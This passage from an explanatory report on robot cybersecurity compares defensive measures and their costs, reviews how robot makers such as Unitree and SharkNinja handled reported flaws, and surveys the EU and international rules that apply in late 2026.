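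Makers, especially start-ups, may leave out basic protection. Mike Medoff of the certification company exida told Plant Engineering that start-ups typically concentrate on releasing a product, although some had begun asking for help from the beginning. Even a careful maker cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose robot arm. An integrator may open network ports that the maker had closed, and an operator may keep the default password or put off an update.

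Researchers can also fail. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they withheld attack details until patches were available, yet their paper gives the default login of a server that could command hundreds of lawnmowers. But if researchers keep quiet, owners won't know to unplug their machines.

### Five defences and their costs

| Measure | Flaw it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unique credentials | One leaked password opens every robot of a model | The maker must create, store and replace a secret for each robot |
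| Signed updates | Anyone can install altered firmware | Owners lose some freedom to run their own software |
| Separated networks | An intruder in the office network can reach the robots | Remote repair and production monitoring are harder to set up |
| Least privilege | One hacked program or device controls everything | Older programs may stop working, and a controller may slow down |
| Independent safety circuits | A hacked controller can switch off the protections | Extra hardware, and rewiring when the safety functions change |

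Least privilege means that each user, program or device gets only the access it needs. Unique credentials achieve little without it. Every Shark vacuum had its own certificate, but some of those certificates gave permission to command other people's vacuums.

Signing is simple for a window-cleaning robot, which runs only its maker's software. A factory robot also runs programs that customers write and often change. Maggi and colleagues suggested that the maker sign the firmware and give each customer a certificate for signing programs, valid only on that customer's robots. To keep programming convenient, the controller could accept unsigned programs in manual mode and require a signature before switching to automatic. An engineer could sign the finished program with a smart card plugged into the teach pendant. An attacker might still upload a program, but the robot would not run it in automatic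 mode.

Robot programs don't need access to the whole operating system. Maggi and colleagues proposed running them in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the system, so that a flaw in a customer's program would not expose the controller. Programs that had relied on wider access would then need changes.

Separating the factory network from the office network keeps some intruders out, but Maggi and colleagues warned makers against trusting everything inside the factory network. A controller should check data from a connected camera as carefully as data from an unknown source, since someone may have hacked the camera.

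Independent safety circuits limit the harm when other measures fail. For example, if the enabling switch on the pendant has its own wire to the controller, altered software on the pendant cannot fake the signal that the operator is pressing it. Such a circuit would not have kept the ABB robot from drawing a crooked line, because the arm did nothing that a safety function would stop.

Most of these measures are much cheaper to build into a new design than to add to a robot already in use. Adding them later usually means stopping production, and a new access rule may block a legitimate command. For existing factory robots, Maggi and colleagues therefore recommended starting with software that detects attacks without blocking anything. Flaws in cloud services, such as Shark's, are an exception.

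### How makers responded to reports

IOActive says that four of the six companies it contacted in 2017 replied, that two promised repairs but never delivered them, and that one flaw was patched more than a year later. It does not name the companies in this count, so the count is hard to check against their own statements. Universal Robots, one of the six, later added a firewall and a way to encrypt connections, so "never" would be too strong if it was one of the two that promised repairs.

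IOActive thinks little has changed since. Its main evidence is a 2026 reply from Hypershell, the exoskeleton maker, saying that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The quotation comes from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who tried to contact all three manufacturers in their study. They mention no reply from Hookii or HOBOT.

Unitree's behaviour improved. In 2025 the researchers behind the first Bluetooth attack on its robots complained of "no meaningful engagement", according to PC Gamer. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw* reports that the company instead responded publicly, saying that the robots work offline by default and, when connected, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that a G1 sent out sensor data every 300 seconds.

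A year later, Unitree closed the hole in its cloud service within about two months of Laflamme's report, Paganini writes. It also paid him $6,700 in rewards, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., and he praised its security team. It did less well at informing owners. On 28 August, The Hacker News could find no guidance from Unitree that named a repaired firmware version. The new firmware came out four days later.

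SharkNinja repaired its cloud service too, but slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports the researcher tokay0's account of what happened in 2026, up to the repair:

- 1 March: he reports the flaw.
- 12 March: SharkNinja acknowledges the report.
- 27 April: the company says it is reviewing the flaw.
- 3 July: it promises a repair by 10 July, a date it then misses.
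- Later in July: he publishes his method while the flaw is still open.
- 20 July: the company repairs the flaw, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware on 21 July that it had "completely addressed" the flaw. The fix took 141 days, even though it required no new firmware, and its timing suggests that publication helped. DJI fixed a comparable flaw in its Romo vacuums within weeks, and the man who found it received $30,000.

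Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe ignoring vulnerability reports as a pattern among East Asian manufacturers. The 2026 cases don't support this very well, since SharkNinja, an American company, was slower than the Chinese companies DJI and Unitree. Ecovacs, also Chinese, gave the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, a list of affected models and versions. Owners of its T30 vacuums can learn from CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station* that versions before 1.100.0 have a fixed key and accept updates without an integrity check.

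In each of these few publicised cases, the company itself decided whether to repair the flaw, and how fast. Companies may behave differently when nobody is about to publish the flaw.

### What the rules covered around 2016

Safety standards for industrial robots did not tell engineers to plan for attackers. Carmakers had more guidance. In January 2016 the engineering association SAE International published J3061, a voluntary guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity. Maggi and colleagues cited it as an example for robotics to follow.

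In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including surgical robots. In 2014 it issued guidance on the cybersecurity of new devices, and in December 2016 it issued guidance on devices already in use. Since 2023, the law has also required companies that want to sell a new connected medical device to give the FDA a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components.

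### What the rules require in December 2026

| Rule | Products | What it asks of the maker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Deal with attacks that could affect safety | Voluntary standard |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control equipment | Meet seven groups of security requirements | Voluntary standard |
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles | Manage security over the vehicle's whole life | Binding on all new cars in the EU since July 2024 |
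| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including industrial robots | Protect safety software and connections against tampering | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products | Report attacks now, and build in security later | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 |

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only where an attack could affect safety. One part is for robot makers and the other for integrators, so both have to consider attackers. The standard does not protect a company's production secrets or cover home robots.

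IEC 62443 is broader. According to Plant Engineering, its seven requirements are to identify users, limit what each may do, protect software from manipulation, keep data confidential, restrict the flow of data between parts of the system, respond to incidents and keep the system available. Suppliers, integrators and operators can all use it. An assessor can also give a product a security level, so buyers have information that isn't on the data sheet. Stanley recommends that robot makers meet as many of the requirements as possible, but leaves the choice to them.

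Carmakers can no longer choose whether to manage cyber risks, at least in the EU and other places that apply UN Regulation 155. A carmaker must show an approval authority that it has a system for managing these risks from development until after production ends, and that it has assessed and treated the risks of each type of vehicle. Without both, it cannot get the type approved for sale. The United States does not apply the regulation, so American safety law would still govern a Jeep sold there.

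### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a directive from 2006. Two of its safety requirements concern attackers. Point 1.1.9 requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, "does not lead to a hazardous situation", as quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The maker must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must record evidence when someone changes them.

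Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. It also requires a five-year log of changes to the safety software. A plain checksum like the one on the cobots that Apa attacked would be hard to defend under these rules.

Industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone these two points until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. The EU amended the regulation in 2026, but the change concerned AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from July, and a later document from the Northern Ireland Assembly still give 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation starts to apply. Until then, the 2006 directive applies.

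In May 2026 the EU removed machinery from the part of its AI Act that would have directly imposed strict requirements on safety functions such as detecting people with a learned model. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. In the meantime, a robot maker must still build a safe machine, but no binding rule specifies how to test the model.

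### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers almost any hardware or software that connects to a device or network, along with the cloud services it depends on. The act excludes vehicles and medical devices, which have their own rules. According to Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025), from December 2027 a company may sell a new product in the EU only if the product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities and comes with secure default settings. The maker must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and give researchers a contact address for reporting flaws.

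The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Mondaq's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that the duty continues after the maker stops supporting the product.

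Many of the flaws found in 2026 would break the main rules if they appeared in a robot sold new in the EU after December 2027. A root password shared by 11,000 yard robots would violate the requirement for secure defaults. Hypershell would breach its duties if it refused all reports of flaws. Because the act covers cloud services, SharkNinja's overly broad permissions would count as a flaw in the vacuum.

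The 24-hour reporting deadline applies only when there is evidence that an attacker has used the flaw, so a researcher's report alone does not trigger it. There was no such evidence for the Shark vacuums, so SharkNinja could have taken just as long under the reporting rules alone.

The rules leave a bigger gap for older robots. The main duties apply only to products that reach the market from December 2027, or that someone substantially modifies after that. A factory arm installed in 2026 may work until the 2040s without having to meet those duties.

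### The dispute over mandatory rules

The industry's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) puts the cost of compliance at more than €1 million for each platform, the basic design that several models share. The items it lists add up to €1.33 million, of which €1.2 million would pay six people for two years and the rest would cover training and analysis. This comes to about €13 per robot for a company that sells 100,000 robots based on one platform, but €1,330 per robot for a company that sells only 1,000, which is far too much for a cheap vacuum cleaner.

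So the rules do favour large makers if the estimate is right, though it comes from associations that wanted more time. The associations also say that meeting two overlapping laws would cost some manufacturers an extra €5 million. They add that 70% of this is unavoidable, so a later date would presumably save only part of it. Small companies can get training, testing and EU funding, according to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* (2026), and the EU may simplify their paperwork.

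The associations' argument about timing is stronger. Makers normally show that they comply with EU law by following harmonised standards, which turn its general requirements into technical ones. The standards for the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity points were not due until late 2026, weeks before the rules apply, and those for the Cyber Resilience Act were still missing in October. Without these standards, a maker that designs a robot now may choose a method that an inspector later rejects.

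According to IBF Solutions, the European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay in November 2025. It said that makers had long had to deal with hazards from remote access, and that companies that had done nothing since the new rules were announced would not use extra time either. This argument is persuasive for the simplest flaws, such as robots sharing a root password, because makers can recognise them without a harmonised standard.

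Companies may also comply only on paper. The Cyber Resilience Act lets makers assess most ordinary products themselves. Outside assessors check certain "important" and "critical" products, and robots as such are on neither list. ABB's controller, which stored its scrambled passwords together with the key, could still have passed a checklist that required only a login and scrambled passwords. Regulators can fine companies that break the rules, but they first have to find the flaw, which takes the same skilled testing that researchers do now.

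Even so, voluntary measures leave the lemons problem in place, while a legal minimum makes every maker pay for security. A legal minimum seems worth the cost for basic protections such as unique passwords and signed updates, which are well understood and which an inspector can test. It is less clear that small makers should have to produce all the documentation the associations describe, with a separate software list for each of a machine's 100 or more digital components.

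### Have rules changed any products?

The clearest example is the petrol Porsche Macan, which Porsche stopped selling in the EU in 2024 because updating the old design to meet UN Regulation 155 would have cost too much. The regulation therefore took at least one older design off the market, but finding out whether the cars that replaced it are harder to hack would require testing old and new models in the same way.

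There is no comparable evidence for robots, and it is too early to expect much. The Machinery Regulation does not apply yet, and the Cyber Resilience Act has required reports for less than three months. Unitree and SharkNinja made their 2026 repairs after researchers reported the flaws, and neither company is known to have acted because of a regulator.
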